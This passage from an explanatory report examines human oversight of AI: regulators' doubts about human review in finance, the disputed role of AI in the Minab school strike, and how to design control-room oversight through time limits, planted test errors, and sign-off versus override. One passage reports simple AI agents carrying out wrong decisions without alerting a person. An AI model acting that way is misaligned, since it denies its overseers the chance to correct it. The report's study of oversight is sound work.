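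Financial regulators raised doubts about human review in 2026. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reported in May that executives at the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), an international body that monitors the financial system, thought it more important that firms retain overall accountability. In June the FSB asked for comments on 12 proposed "sound practices" to help senior managers adopt AI, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

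The volume of decisions in finance is a strong argument for this position. A bank that screens a million card payments a day would need almost 350 people on eight-hour shifts to spend ten seconds on each, which is too short for a useful check. A manager responsible for the whole system can instead set limits, review a sample of decisions and stop the system if losses rise. Ghanem predicts that sampling will catch more errors than individual approval when volumes are high, but nobody has tested this directly.

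The argument is weaker for a control room. A bank can refund a customer whose payment it blocked by mistake, so it can tolerate finding some errors afterwards. A control room that acts on 2,000 recommendations a year has five or six a day to check, and some of the errors would be irreversible.

### The Minab strike

Military targeting can involve many decisions and irreversible errors. The US-Israeli war on Iran began on 28 February 2026. According to Newsweek's *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (2026), Maven, an AI-enabled system from the US company Palantir, helped strike more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours. One strike in the war killed about 120 children at a school in Minab.

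AI's role in that strike is disputed. Press reports citing US officials blame outdated intelligence, ignored warnings and over-reliance on AI. The Pentagon had not released its findings by 26 November. Palantir says there is no evidence that its software was at fault, as Outlook India reported in *Outdated Intelligence, Stale Imagery* (2026).

Maven reportedly ran Anthropic's AI model Claude at the time. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in June that a human makes the final decision and that he didn't know what role, if any, Claude had in the strike, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic's CEO says he doesn't know if Claude was used...* (2026).

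The software may have worked as its makers intended, using old information, and a person may also have approved the target. Human approval shows who formally made the decision, but not whether that person had a realistic chance of noticing the school.

The pace alone doesn't show whether the targets were properly checked. A thousand targets in 24 hours is one every 86 seconds, but many people can work at once. Checking each target for half an hour would take 500 hours of work, or about 21 people working at any given time. Even a careful check would fail if the reviewers used the same outdated intelligence as the software. To judge whether oversight worked, investigators would need to find out how long the reviewers had, whether they could consult a newer, independent source, who received the warnings and who had the authority to stop the strike.

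The EU AI Act would not have applied even if its rules had been in force, because it excludes systems used exclusively for military purposes.

### Designing the job

A control room can specify most of what an overseer needs in advance, along with a warning sign that the arrangement isn't working. The following table adapts a list by Ghanem:

| Condition | Arrangement in the control room | Warning sign |
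|---|---|---|
| Time | Engineers have longer to decide than a careful check takes | Checks get shorter as the queue grows |
| Authority | Nobody's pay or promotion suffers for rejecting advice in good faith | Engineers never reject advice, although tests show that the assistant errs |
| Information | The screen shows the age of the measurements and how uncertain the assistant is | Decision records lack these details |
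| Own judgement first | Engineers note their preferred remedy before they see the assistant's | Their notes almost always match its advice |
| Practice | Engineers regularly work without the assistant | They catch fewer errors unaided than they did last year |
| Power to stop | Engineers test the stop control in drills | Stopping takes longer than an overload allows |

Forming a judgement before seeing the AI's advice has a mixed record. Ghanem cites an experiment in which it reduced over-reliance on AI. But all of Chanda and colleagues' doctors answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 cases where CORA was wrong. Answering first also uses up part of the engineer's eight minutes. A control room might require it only for the most dangerous actions and for a random sample of the rest. The sample would at least show how often engineers change a good decision because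 of bad advice.

Practice carries some risk too, because engineers may make more mistakes than the assistant. Suppose they handle 100 of the year's 2,000 decisions alone, and cause a severe failure once in 10,000 decisions while the assistant does so once in 100,000. The practice then adds one blackout in about 110 years. That risk is worth accepting if the practice keeps 20 engineers able to take over in a storm, and the control room can reduce it by running some of the practice in the simulator.

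**Planted errors** keep engineers alert and measure d. Airports already do this by inserting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures that security staff examine. An assistant that meets its target makes a dangerous recommendation only about once every five years, far too rarely to judge anyone's vigilance. Two planted errors a month would provide 29 tests in about 15 months. If the engineers caught all 29, that would support the same nine-in-ten claim for them as for the simulator.

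The software must block a planted action if an engineer approves it. Planted errors should resemble the assistant's own, or engineers will learn to spot the planted ones and miss the real ones. Testers should also record wrong rejections, because an engineer who rejected everything would catch every planted error.

Adding a second engineer can help or harm, depending on whether either engineer can reject the assistant's advice alone or both must agree. Suppose the assistant errs in 0.5% of cases, and two engineers, judging independently, each catch half of the errors and wrongly reject 1% of correct outputs. If either can reject a recommendation, they catch 75% of errors, but the overall error rate, including wrongful rejections, rises to 2.1%. If both must agree, they catch only 25% of errors, but the overall rate falls to 0.38%. In a control room where a blackout would be far worse than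 a needless rejection, either engineer should be able to reject a recommendation. A team that drafts reports should require both to agree. If the engineers discuss the case first, their judgments are no longer independent, so the benefit will be smaller.

**Required sign-off and optional override** differ in what happens when the person does nothing. Seck (2026), in *Governed Reasoning for Institutional AI*, argues that the ability to override a system lets people correct errors, but requiring their approval first prevents consequential actions from going ahead without them. Suppose the assistant tries to open a breaker while the engineer is on the phone. The breaker opens if override is optional but stays closed if sign-off is required.

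Seck built a system that stops for human approval when it judges a case too uncertain or too important to settle alone, and tested it on 11 appeals against decisions by health insurers. The system sent its wrong answers to a person before they took effect, while two simpler AI agents each carried out five or six wrong decisions without alerting anyone. This is a very small test by the system's own designer, and it shows only that the errors reached a reviewer, not that the reviewer would have caught them.

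Required sign-off suits irreversible actions that there is time to check, while optional override suits actions that can't wait but are easy to reverse. Ghanem would let an AI take the second kind of action within limits that an accountable person has set in advance, with a sample audited later. Ghanem would not let the AI take actions that are both irreversible and too urgent for a person to check. On a grid, conventional protective equipment already handles many of these cases.

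There must also be enough people to do the required sign-offs. An engineer who needs six minutes for a proper check can complete 80 in an eight-hour shift with no breaks or other duties. If the assistant sends 200 actions for approval in a shift, the control room needs at least three engineers for this work alone, or it must decide beforehand which actions can go ahead without a signature.
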